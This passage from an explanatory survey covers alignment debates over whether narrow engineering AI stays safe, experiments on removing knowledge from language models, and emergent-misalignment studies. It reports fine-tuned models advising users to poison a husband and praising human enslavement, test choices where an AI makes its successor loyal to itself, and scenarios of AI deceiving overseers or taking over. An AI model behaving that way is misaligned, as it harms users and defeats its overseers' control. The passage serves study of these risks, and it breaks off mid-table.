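One commenter tried the exercise alone, playing both attacker and defender. The attacker first proposed that an AI imitating Alice would decide to kill the researchers who are making AI more capable. The defender answered that nothing Alice has written would predict this. The attacker then proposed a bureaucracy that causes the deaths without anyone feeling responsible, which the defender called a wild departure from interpreting neurons. The commenter moved slightly towards Karnofsky's view but thought an expert attacker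 might have won.

A later review beneath the *Discussion* was written after OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 had shown how much reinforcement learning can add, and the reviewer questions whether a small amount of it would be enough. The reviewer also thinks that both of Karnofsky's replies depend on the model being a fairly bad imitation of Alice. Alice has never built nanobots to take over the world, but she may never have been in a situation where she would think it right. A good enough imitation would build them in such a situation, and it might misjudge whether it was in one. Developers would need an imitation that is good enough to be useful but not good enough to be dangerous, and the reviewer doubts that this is possible.

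The reviewer sees the dispute over the need for reflection as mostly "a battle of intuitions" but leans towards Soares, because even purely mental work requires planning how to think and some examination of one's methods. The reviewer's own work on alignment had led to much reflection about values. The reviewer concludes that neither side has a decisive case, but that ignoring the danger without much stronger arguments would be deeply unwise.

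### How far shallow heuristics can go

In a September 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky and Ngo had already argued about whether an AI could do hard intellectual work without the habits that worry Soares. Ngo suggested that an AI trained only to prove theorems might far surpass people without having any goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that tasks that look different often rely on the same deep abilities. For example, developers who train a system to drive red cars very well should expect it to be able to drive blue ones too. He thought the abilities people use to prove theorems are similarly close to those they use to make hand axes and manipulate one another.

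He made an exception for formal proof. He thought a "shallow mind" might find a machine-readable proof of one theorem slightly beyond human reach, if that were all the world needed. Such a system would memorise a great many simple patterns from practice proofs and search through combinations of them, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. Mathematicians also set themselves subgoals, so something would have to direct the search, but he thought this part might not need to be reflective.

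Yudkowsky considered science much harder to do this way. People have to understand and judge scientific results, whereas a computer can check a proof. A scientific AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, so it must model it. It often has to design experiments too, which means planning actions for their consequences. He agreed with Ngo that these demands vary, and that analysing data from a particle collider the AI didn't build or run would be less dangerous than active science.

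Ngo thought an AI could have only a limited ability to plan and act in the world. He imagined one trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days, which would reason well about the results but lose track of what it was doing if it ran for a month. It might also have very little situational awareness, because its training had not required any. Yudkowsky answered that an AI can unexpectedly exceed such limits. As he remembered it, a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) had turned out to handle about 4,000.

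In his November 2021 summary of this debate, Shah described Yudkowsky as saying that an AI made of "long lists of shallow heuristics" would probably not become better than people at alignment research. Yudkowsky objected that this was too mild. He said that an AI able to do such research is dangerous because the work itself is so powerful, regardless of how the AI does it. He wrote that asking a safely weak system to do work strong enough to save the world is like asking for "nonwet water".

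Ngo asked Shah to change the summary too, because Ngo had meant any system without the combination of intelligence and independence needed to destroy the world, not only narrow systems. That could include a very general AI that only answers questions. Shah doubted that there is a sharp line between heuristics and planning. He expected heuristics to become gradually less shallow until they produced the kind of plans that Yudkowsky worries about. If so, developers might get a lot of useful research from systems partway along.

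Yudkowsky asked what a safely narrow AI could do for alignment. Shah suggested one that examines a network and gives each neuron a name people can understand, one that rewrites the network as a readable program, and one that searches for inputs that would make another AI behave badly. Alice does the first of these jobs until she runs out of neurons. Yudkowsky regarded all three as more of the tricks researchers were already planning to try. He thought they might give people better evidence that an AI was planning to kill them, but not a way to stop it. Shah pointed out that developers could train the other AI on the bad inputs. They disagreed less about whether narrow AI could do these jobs than about whether the jobs would be enough.

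*Without fundamental advances* gives a reason why lists of heuristics might fail at projects on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project, where people can describe the result they want but not the steps that lead to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a project meets 20 obstacles in a row, each of ten possible kinds, and the right response depends on everything that came before. A complete list of responses would need about 10²⁰ entries. An AI can store far less if it keeps a description of the result and works out each response when it needs one.

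Such an AI is at least roughly consequentialist, meaning that it chooses actions for their results. The report defines a purely consequentialist goal as one for which, once the future state is known, the actions that led to it say nothing more about success:

P(success | future state, actions) = P(success | future state)

A rule such as "never lie to the client" doesn't fit this formula, because it concerns the actions themselves. An AI can have both kinds of aim, and the report does not claim that it would do anything to get results. But it warns that simple rules are easy to get around. For example, an AI that is forbidden to say anything false can still mislead a client by choosing which facts to mention.

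### Research without an answer key

The difference between proving theorems and doing other research is also central to a debate over what Soares calls the "sharp left turn". In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts that AI systems will eventually perform very well in domains far beyond their training, but that their alignment will not carry over. He compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but once people could reason about the world in general, they invented contraception.

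Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that human abilities leapt ahead for reasons specific to evolution. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of that learning is lost when they die, and natural selection only slightly changes the next generation's traits. People escaped this limit by passing on ideas in large amounts. Language models already take in human ideas in bulk, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar leap from them.

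Steven Byrnes, an AI safety and neuroscience researcher, thinks this leaves out much of how people make progress. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he describes how people generate and share ideas, select the ones that make sense, and build on those without any fixed limit. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody has given them any new data.

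An AI can do something similar in chess, because a program can determine who won, and in formal mathematics, because software such as Lean can check whether a proof is correct. No such program exists for philosophy, law, business strategy or the question of how to build AI that leads to a good future. In those fields people rely on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else they know. Experiments can replace some of this discernment in science and engineering, but he thinks that deciding which experiments are worth doing and interpreting their results still requires it.

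Byrnes expects future AIs to have all three ingredients, although he thought the models of January 2025 did not have them significantly. Such an AI would keep coming up with new ideas and options. Failed predictions would correct its mistakes about facts, but nothing comparable would correct its mistakes about what is good. Soares relies on the same imbalance. But Byrnes is not sure that an AI that thinks about its own thinking will end up revising its goals, and he regards that step as neither safe by default nor doomed.

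### Bridges, drugs and theorems

The premise most relevant to bridges and drugs is that an AI needs general problem-solving habits once known methods run out. Suppose an AI is looking for a molecule that blocks a protein, and every candidate damages the liver. It has to ask why it wanted to block the protein, just as the bridge AI has to ask why it wanted a lighter cable. An AI designing an ordinary road bridge may never have to ask such a question, because engineers already have reliable methods for building one. Developers therefore can't rely on a technical subject to keep an AI from reflecting, but they can reduce its need to reflect by choosing problems that existing methods nearly solve.

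The premise that good conduct comes late could apply even more strongly to an engineering AI that has never learned about people. Alice's imitator has at least read about people who refrain from doing harm. A system trained only on loads and chemical bonds would have no such examples to imitate if it developed aims of its own. But it would know less about how to get past its overseers, which is the advantage Kumar and Garrabrant hoped for. That advantage is smaller in drug design, because an AI that knows which molecules heal people may also know which ones poison them.

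The computer-checked proofs of famous problems that AI systems produced in 2026 went beyond known methods too, but the goal of a proof is fixed. An AI looking for one may abandon many approaches and ask what else might work. If it asks why it wanted a certain lemma, the final reason is that the lemma would help prove the theorem. Nobody will accept a different theorem instead, whereas a city that asked for a bridge might accept a ferry.

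Such proofs therefore don't settle Soares's claim about research where the question itself may have to change. Yudkowsky had already treated formal proof as a separate case in 2021.

How far an engineering AI could work in the same way depends on how much of its task people can state as exactly as a theorem. *Without fundamental advances* suggests a criterion for a cancer cure: the treatment removes every cancer cell, leaves the other cells intact and leaves the patient "otherwise unharmed". A laboratory can count cells, but it is partly up to the patient whether being cured but always exhausted counts as unharmed. An AI that never considers human interests would need somebody to settle that question before it began.

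## Experiments that remove knowledge from a model

STEM AI, Drexler's specialists and Dalrymple's boxed AI all depend on developers being able to keep a subject out of a capable model. Researchers have tried this with real language models. Because they want to prevent misuse, they have mostly worked on dangerous subjects, such as the biology behind weapons, or on harmless stand-ins, such as medicine or Spanish. None of them set out to build an engineer that ignores people, but doing so poses the same technical problem of removing one body of knowledge while leaving the rest working.

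### Leaving the text out

The most direct method is data filtering, removing text on a topic before pretraining so that the model never learns from it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a network stores what it has learned. They used another language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on biology relevant to weapons. Their strictest filter then removed every training document that contained at least two of those terms, 8–9% of the total. They knew this would also remove harmless biology, but preferred removing too much to removing too little.

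O'Brien and colleagues had to change the standard test to measure the effect, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, while guessing scores 25%. In a version where the models could not compare the answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge or common sense. The researchers then tried to restore the removed biology by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of it. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models that had been given safeguards only after pretraining.

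Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, got a smaller effect at Anthropic. Removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered a model's score on a test of such knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a reduction of a third, because they measure from the 25% that guessing would score:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

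The unfiltered model scored not far above chance, so there was little knowledge to remove. The classifier that was best at spotting harmful text in artificial examples did not help with real text. When the team added it to their filter as a second step, the model's score on weapons questions rose slightly. They suspect that the artificial examples differed too much from real documents. Documents about people are unlikely to be easier to identify than documents about weapons.

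Companies reveal little about how they filter their models' training data. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the pretraining data of a model whose parameters anyone can download. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the big developers are "incredibly secretive" about this.

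Filtering whole documents is wasteful when only a sentence or two is about the topic. An article on growing vegetables in water may mention food poisoning once, and a document filter has to keep or drop the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, hid individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge but keep biology in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the damage by how much computing an ordinary model would need to become equally bad at predicting medical text. For their largest model, this was about one seven-thousandth of the computing they had used, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering.

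The largest model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It became slightly worse at biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. One filtered model explained that bone cysts "are a type of bacteria". An AI that designs chips might well manage with a similar gap in its knowledge.

### Making a trained model forget

Filtering requires developers to train a model from the beginning, which is very expensive for a large one. Unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose knowledge, costs much less but tends to hide the knowledge rather than erase it.

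Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed this with small models of 100 million parameters. One had learned English and Korean, and the other only English. They trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, even when reading Korean. When they then taught both models Korean, the bilingual model recovered it quickly, while the English-only model learned it slowly. They also trained a new network, starting from random parameters, to copy the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

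The two models behaved alike, but one still had most of what it needed to read Korean. Similarly, an engineering AI that has stopped showing any knowledge of people may still have that knowledge, so watching what it does is not enough to confirm that the knowledge is gone.

Lee and colleagues' remedy is to unlearn first and then distil, which means training a new network to imitate the old one's outputs. What the old network no longer shows, the new one mostly doesn't learn, although a student can sometimes pick up its teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to them. To save computing, developers can start from a damaged copy of the old network instead of a random one:

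new parameters = (1 − α) × old parameters + α × β × random noise

Here α sets how much of the old network to destroy, and β sets the strength of the noise. When α is 0, nothing changes, and when both are 1, the network starts from scratch. More damage makes the forgetting last longer but takes more computation to repair. At its strongest, the method made forgetting as lasting as perfect filtering did, with 60–80% of the computation, and developers had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

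The results were less impressive on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. Removing knowledge related to weapons lowered its score on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, by 4.88%, and some rival methods achieved a similar trade-off between removing knowledge and preserving other abilities. Lee and colleagues think this is because they retrained the model on too little text.

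### Parts that developers can delete

Another approach lets a model learn about a topic but controls where the knowledge is stored. Training adjusts each parameter according to a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would improve the model's predictions. Developers can reserve some parameters for text about viruses and set the gradients of the others to zero whenever such text appears. That text then changes only the reserved parameters, which developers can delete later.

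*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the method and applied it to a 0.7-billion-parameter model, sending 20 tokens such as "virus" and "vaccine" to a small reserved part. The researchers then deleted that part and retrained the model on some virology. Its prediction error on weapons-related biology was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with an increase of 0.032 on ordinary educational text.

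*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called selective gradient masking, also developed with researchers at Anthropic. Text that a classifier recognises as on the topic changes only the reserved part of the model. The model has to predict some of the text on other subjects with the reserved part switched off, so that it learns to manage without it. Unlabelled text can change any part of the model.

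The advantage of this arrangement is that it copes with mistakes. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, text on the topic mostly changes that part, even if the classifier missed it. Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model that had learned from children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so the share that leaked was

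965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

With filtering, any text the classifier misses stays in the training data, and the model learns from it as usual. A second experiment removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a model with four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Developers can switch each module on or off, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering the training data. As the models grew, the reduced models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size in the deleted subjects, but larger reduced models were still better at those subjects than smaller ones. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used the method in its production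 models.

These methods have to be in place from the start of pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to large models that already exist. It works on mixture-of-experts models, where each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. Jin and colleagues find the experts that handle dangerous text more often than ordinary text and add copies of them. They then train the copies only on dangerous text and the original experts only on ordinary text, so that the originals gradually lose the dangerous knowledge. Finally, they delete the copies and use a light round of unlearning to remove the dangerous knowledge that remains in other parts of the model.

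Deleting the copies in Qwen3.5, a Chinese model with 35 billion parameters, lowered its score on weapons-related biology by 48.4 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens then raised the score from 32.4% to 42.8%. After the best competing method, the same fine-tuning raised the score from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

| Study | Largest model (parameters) | What it removed | Cost to other abilities | After further training |
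|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Weapons-related biology | None observed | Resisted 305 million tokens on the topic |
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" | Knowledge of weapons of mass destruction | No significant drop | Not tested |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Slightly weaker biology | Relearning took 13 times as many tokens as after unlearning |
| Lee and colleagues | About 2 billion | Korean, multiplication and division, weapons-related knowledge | 4.88% on MMLU in the largest model | Small models relearned about as slowly as filtered ones |
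| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Spanish, biology | About 5% more computing | Relearning biology took 350 steps, against 50 after unlearning |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, specialised code | Very little | About as lasting as filtering |
| Jin and colleagues | 35 billion | Weapons-related biology, cyberattacks | Under 3 points on MMLU | Rose by about 10 points after ordinary fine-tuning |

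The tests differ too much to rank the methods from this table. But the table does show that developers can remove a well-defined subject from a working language model with modest downsides, and that the removal can last through a fair amount of further training. Most of the models are tiny by current standards, and only the newest result comes from models that people might choose for serious engineering.

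### What a model works out anyway

A model that has never read about a subject may still be able to use information about it. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models biology questions and a passage containing the answer, and the models did well. An AI that knew nothing about people could likewise learn about them from its brief or from a reviewer's comments on its earlier designs. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution for models that anyone can download and modify. He writes that aggressive filtering may work for a time, but "it won't hold up as model ...".

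Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models could distinguish medical words from other words almost as well as ordinary models could, but could not reliably distinguish neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models seemed to identify medicine as the subject they hadn't learned. This has a practical use. After the same training in refusing health questions, the model with hidden tokens refused them twice as often as an ordinary model. But it also means an engineering AI might notice that some of its constraints come from a subject it has never studied.

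Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned basic French from English documents that quoted occasional French phrases. In their experiments, filtering the training data became more effective as models grew, but they warn that this trend could reverse once models are capable enough to learn a subject from the few examples that slip through.

A model can learn about people from text that never mentions them. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small language models to predict the next character in the written moves of 16 million games that people had played online. The training data didn't include the rules of chess or the players' names or ratings, but the models still learned to estimate how good the players were.

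Karvonen detected this with a linear probe. As the model reads a game, each of its layers produces a list of 512 numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation *a* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₅₁₂*a*₅₁₂

Karvonen chose the weights using games in which White's rating was known, then tested the probe on new games. A high score meant a strong player. A weighted sum can do very little analysis itself, so if the probe works, the model has probably already done the analysis.

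With the larger, 50-million-parameter model, the probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. A probe on an untrained network with random parameters reached 69.3%, so some of the information is easy to extract from the moves themselves. The model's training accounts for the difference.

A probe can also find information that a model never uses, so Karvonen changed the activations to see how the model's play would change. He subtracted the average activations in weak players' games from those in strong players' games and added the difference to the model's activations as it played. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised its win rate against a weak chess program from 16.7% to 43.2%. A likely explanation is that the random moves had looked like bad play, so the model had predicted more bad moves. Subtracting the same difference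 in normal games cut its win rate from 69.6% to 11.9%.

The chess model therefore has a very limited model of humans, which helps it predict what people will do but contains nothing about what they want outside the game. This supports Kumar and Garrabrant's claim that any task carries some information about people. Similarly, an AI that learned engineering from human designs could learn to distinguish careful designers from hurried ones, because that would help it predict the next component. Developers could avoid this by training it on randomly generated circuits, but it would also miss what good engineers know.

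### Ignorance or good examples

All these experiments test whether a model can lack certain knowledge. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing knowledge about AI makes a model behave better. The internet has many stories and research papers in which AI systems deceive people or seize power, and a model trained on them may come to expect an AI to act that way.

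Researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. The first learned from ordinary text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI and text about sinister non-human minds such as the computer HAL 9000, about 9% of the pretraining data in total. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs in these documents behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of choices between two actions. In one of these choices, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own.

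The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Training text | Situations like those in the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

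Filtering the training data helped, but adding examples of AIs behaving well helped far more. When Tice and colleagues combined the two, the model did about as well as with the good examples alone. They point out that in many of the good examples, an AI considers a harmful action and decides against it. The filtered data contained hardly any examples of an AI facing such a decision.

The difference persisted after further training to make the models helpful and safe. With a prompt that encouraged good behaviour, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on extra bad examples now did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because training can more easily correct behaviour that a model can already identify. Adding good examples lowered average scores across seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

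Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long project, and these models are too weak to carry one out. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind, because each took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip. Still, their results count against the hope that an AI will be safe because it has never thought about how to treat people, since an engineering AI without models of humans would be much like their filtered model.

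O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering works for weapons biology but worked less well when other researchers used it to prevent toxic language. Facts about viruses are precise and come from a small number of documents, so a model trained without those documents doesn't learn them. A tendency to be rude doesn't depend on precise facts, and a model may need to understand rudeness to avoid it. If they are right, knowledge of people would be hard to remove. Some of it consists of precise facts, such as the findings of psychology experiments, but a model can learn from almost anything people write that they get tired, trust experts and skim long reports.

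### Why people are harder to remove than viruses

In the talk *Gradient Routing* (2024), Alex Turner, who supervised the original gradient-routing research, explained that a model that learns to help with machine learning research may also learn to model human psychology. He wanted the help without the model "thinking so much about how to game us". Penalising the model for using what it knows about people might only teach it to hide the knowledge, so he proposed letting it learn about people but controlling where it stores that knowledge, so that the knowledge could be removed. The demonstrations he described were simpler: they removed knowledge of trees from a model trained on children's stories and steered an agent around a simple grid. None of the studies described here removed knowledge of people or of human minds. Tice and colleagues came closest, by removing text about artificial minds.

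The amount of text is the most obvious obstacle. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's training data contains 500 billion tokens, of which 0.25% are about virology and 95% reveal something about people. A filter that misses 1% of its target would leave 12.5 million tokens about virology, but 4.75 billion about people. The latter is more than 15 times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to restore the missing biology. The model would also have only 25 billion tokens of other text to learn engineering from.

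Gradient masking works better when a classifier misses some text, and developers don't have to discard any text. But Shilov and colleagues needed to reserve only one in 32 attention heads (components that relate words to one another) and 64 of the 4,096 other units in each layer for biology. A part that held all the model's knowledge of people would probably have to be much larger, and would contain much of its knowledge of language. Deleting it might leave the AI unable to understand a request.

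Hiding single tokens raises a different difficulty, because someone must decide which words carry the knowledge. For example, a filter could hide every mention of a train's passengers, but an AI that designs the doors would still need to know how long they must stay open, and it could learn something from that number about how fast people move.

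## Experiments on whether narrow technical training stays narrow

Developers who can't remove a model's knowledge of people could instead fine-tune the model on engineering alone, hoping to change only how it writes code. In experiments, this has mostly worked when the training examples were correct, but often not when they were flawed. A model that learns to write bad code for people may also start giving them malicious advice about money, boredom or marriage.

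### Code with hidden holes

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues were studying how much language models can report about themselves when they found by accident that training a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security hole. Asked to rate itself out of 100, the resulting model gave the security of its code 15 and its own alignment 40, so they tried some harmless questions. The model told a user who was fed up with their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze, and it offered the enslavement of humanity as a philosophical thought.

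GPT-4o fine-tuned on a narrow set of flawed examples gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. Without this training, it almost never gave such answers. The researchers used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad bad behaviour that appears after such narrow fine-tuning.

Evans, who directs the research nonprofit Truthful AI, explains the controls in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. When the team paired the requests with secure code, the misalignment disappeared, so extra training on code was not the cause. The team also tried keeping the insecure code but having users ask for a security hole, for instance to show to a computer security class, and most of the misalignment went away.

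Since the code was the same, the difference must come from how it affected the person who asked for it. The code helps a teacher who wants an example of a security hole, but it leaves a novice who wants a working program with a hidden vulnerability. Evans thinks this is partly why weaker models were less affected. To learn that the answer is bad, a model has to spot the hole and understand that the user didn't ask for it and probably won't notice it. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave misaligned answers less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the researchers asked for code.

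If Evans is right, an AI that knew nothing about people might learn only to write insecure code, because it couldn't tell the teacher from the novice. But low capability alone doesn't protect a model. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes improved sets of flawed examples that produced broader misalignment even in models with only half a billion parameters.

### Wrong answers and bad characters

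In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the effect in other subjects and for its cause inside the model. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, such as law, car maintenance and mathematics, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked the copies 44 test questions. They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

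Training a model on subtly wrong answers to mathematics questions, which seem to have little to do with how anyone treats people, led to misaligned replies 71% of the time. The rate for insecure code was 20%, and Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rate to how they produced the code examples rather than to code itself. Training on correct answers in the same fields caused no misalignment. For an engineering AI, then, the danger comes from flawed training examples, and technical work itself seems harmless.

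The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The reward was only a number, so it couldn't carry traces of a personality as written examples might. They infer that training easily leads a model to general badness, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

To look for this representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They ran the test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. Then they added each feature to the model's activations or subtracted it, much as Karvonen had done with the chess model.

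The feature with the strongest effect is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so it was named the "toxic persona". Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o raised the share of misaligned replies from zero to 57%, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Several other features with strong effects respond to sarcasm.

Their explanation is that a model learns during pretraining to write as many kinds of character. Fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the characters who would readily give them, such as a villain or a sarcastic adviser, and so also strengthens the rest of those characters' behaviour. Some of the reasoning models wrote about adopting a "bad boy persona". OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, identified the feature that had weakened most in the misaligned models. That feature is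 linked to explaining things to people, and restoring it brought the misalignment score below 1%.

Good technical examples seemed to repair the damage as easily as bad ones had caused it. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, its score fell from 17.7% to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked almost as well. But in *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair and found that both depended heavily on superficial features of the examples. Most of the rapid repair disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

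Later work supports the idea of a common mechanism but doesn't settle what it is. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026) traces misalignment to particular attention heads and reports that three of the five most important ones were in the same places in every fine-tuned model. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still dispute why narrow training has such broad effects. It also cites evidence that the measured rate changes a lot when different judges score the same answers, and that the usual test can count a general loss of ability as malice. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the contrast between models trained on flawed examples and those trained on correct ones.

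### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

Wrong answers in mathematics could come from a model that is malicious in general or from one that is honest about everything except mathematics. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues tested why training produces the first kind. They deliberately built a model that behaves badly only when giving medical advice and compared it with one that behaves badly in general. The experiment didn't involve engineering, but it directly measures how hard it is to confine a flaw to one subject.

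After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. The researchers then tried to keep the misalignment from spreading beyond medicine by mixing in good advice on other subjects. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. To eliminate the misaligned general answers, they had to reduce the bad advice to about a twelfth of the examples, and at that level the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

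A penalty worked better. During training, they also showed the model examples from other fields and penalised it for any change in how it handled them:

loss = error on the bad medical advice + λ × change in other fields

The first term is small when the model assigns a high probability to the bad medical answers. The second, weighted by λ, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's. With a large enough λ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but no misaligned answers to the general questions, so a purely narrow flaw is possible.

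A smaller λ sometimes produced a model that only looked narrow. It gave no misaligned answers to the general questions until the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made. They left these models out of the comparison.

They then compared narrow and general versions of three kinds of change to the model. The simplest was a single list of numbers added to the activations of one layer. First they scaled each change up and down and measured the model's error on the bad medical advice. The general version reached a lower error, and it usually needed a smaller change to do so. Next they mixed in noise:

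*x*′ = √(1 − *ε*²) *x* + *ε* *y*

Here *x* is the learned change, *y* is noise at right angles to it, and *ε* sets the amount of noise. The narrow version got worse faster as *ε* grew. Finally, the researchers removed the penalty from the narrow version and kept training it on bad medical advice. It turned into the general version and became misaligned on other subjects too.

It is odd that a model that is bad at everything should fit bad medical advice better than one that specialises in it. One of the researchers suggested, in reply to a commenter, that the narrow model has to recognise each medical question before it answers badly, and that training punishes the occasional failure very heavily. The error on an answer to which the model gives probability *p* is

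error = −ln *p*

Suppose, with invented figures, that the narrow model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 on 95% of medical questions, but fails to recognise the other 5% as medical and gives it only 0.001. The general model gives it 0.7 every time. The narrow model has the higher average probability, about 0.86, but its average error is

0.95 × 0.105 + 0.05 × 6.908 ≈ 0.45

while the general model's is only 0.36. The commenter was not convinced, because language models are very good at telling whether a question is medical. When in doubt, the narrow model could also treat a question as medical without, say, inviting Hitler to dinner. The commenter suggested instead that a simpler policy reaches a good version of itself sooner. The researcher presented the explanation as a possibility that the team had yet to test.

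Evans offers a related explanation based on the model's pretraining text. An assistant that secretly sabotages Python code but is otherwise kind and honest would be a very strange character, and that text contains hardly any like it. A generally malicious assistant is more familiar and fits the examples equally well.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to prevent broad misalignment by changing how the learning rate rises and falls during narrow training. No schedule they tried made the model better aligned in general without making it worse at the narrow task. They could also use the model's activations from before the narrow training to partly predict which questions it would later answer badly, which suggests that the misalignment spreads along connections formed in pretraining.

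Turner, Soligo and colleagues confined the flaw to medicine by training the model to keep its behaviour steady on questions about other subjects. Developers who wanted to keep a flaw in an AI's engineering from affecting how it treats people would similarly have to train it on situations that involve people, which they could not do if the system must never think about people.

### Changing the description of the task

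The classroom-example experiment had already shown that training on the same insecure code can have different effects depending on the request. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this into a general method in *Inoculation Prompting*. They put an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour in front of the training examples, then left it out when they used the model.

In their simplest test, Tan and colleagues trained a model on correct answers to mathematics problems, written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. The researchers think this works because the instruction already leads the model to write in Spanish, so training does little to change its general behaviour.

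A model given the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training could learn to write insecure code while showing very little emergent misalignment. A similar-looking instruction that only mentioned writing code for users didn't help. The method also worked when the misalignment came from fine-tuning on unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. A taste in music harms nobody, so Evans's point about deceived users can't explain every case. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model still treats such answers as a sign of bad intent.

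The protection is incomplete. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the original experiments but also asked the test questions in a form that resembled the training examples. For instance, they made questions resemble coding tasks by telling the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers.

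| Training examples | Model | Ordinary questions | Questions that resemble the training |
|---|---|---|---|
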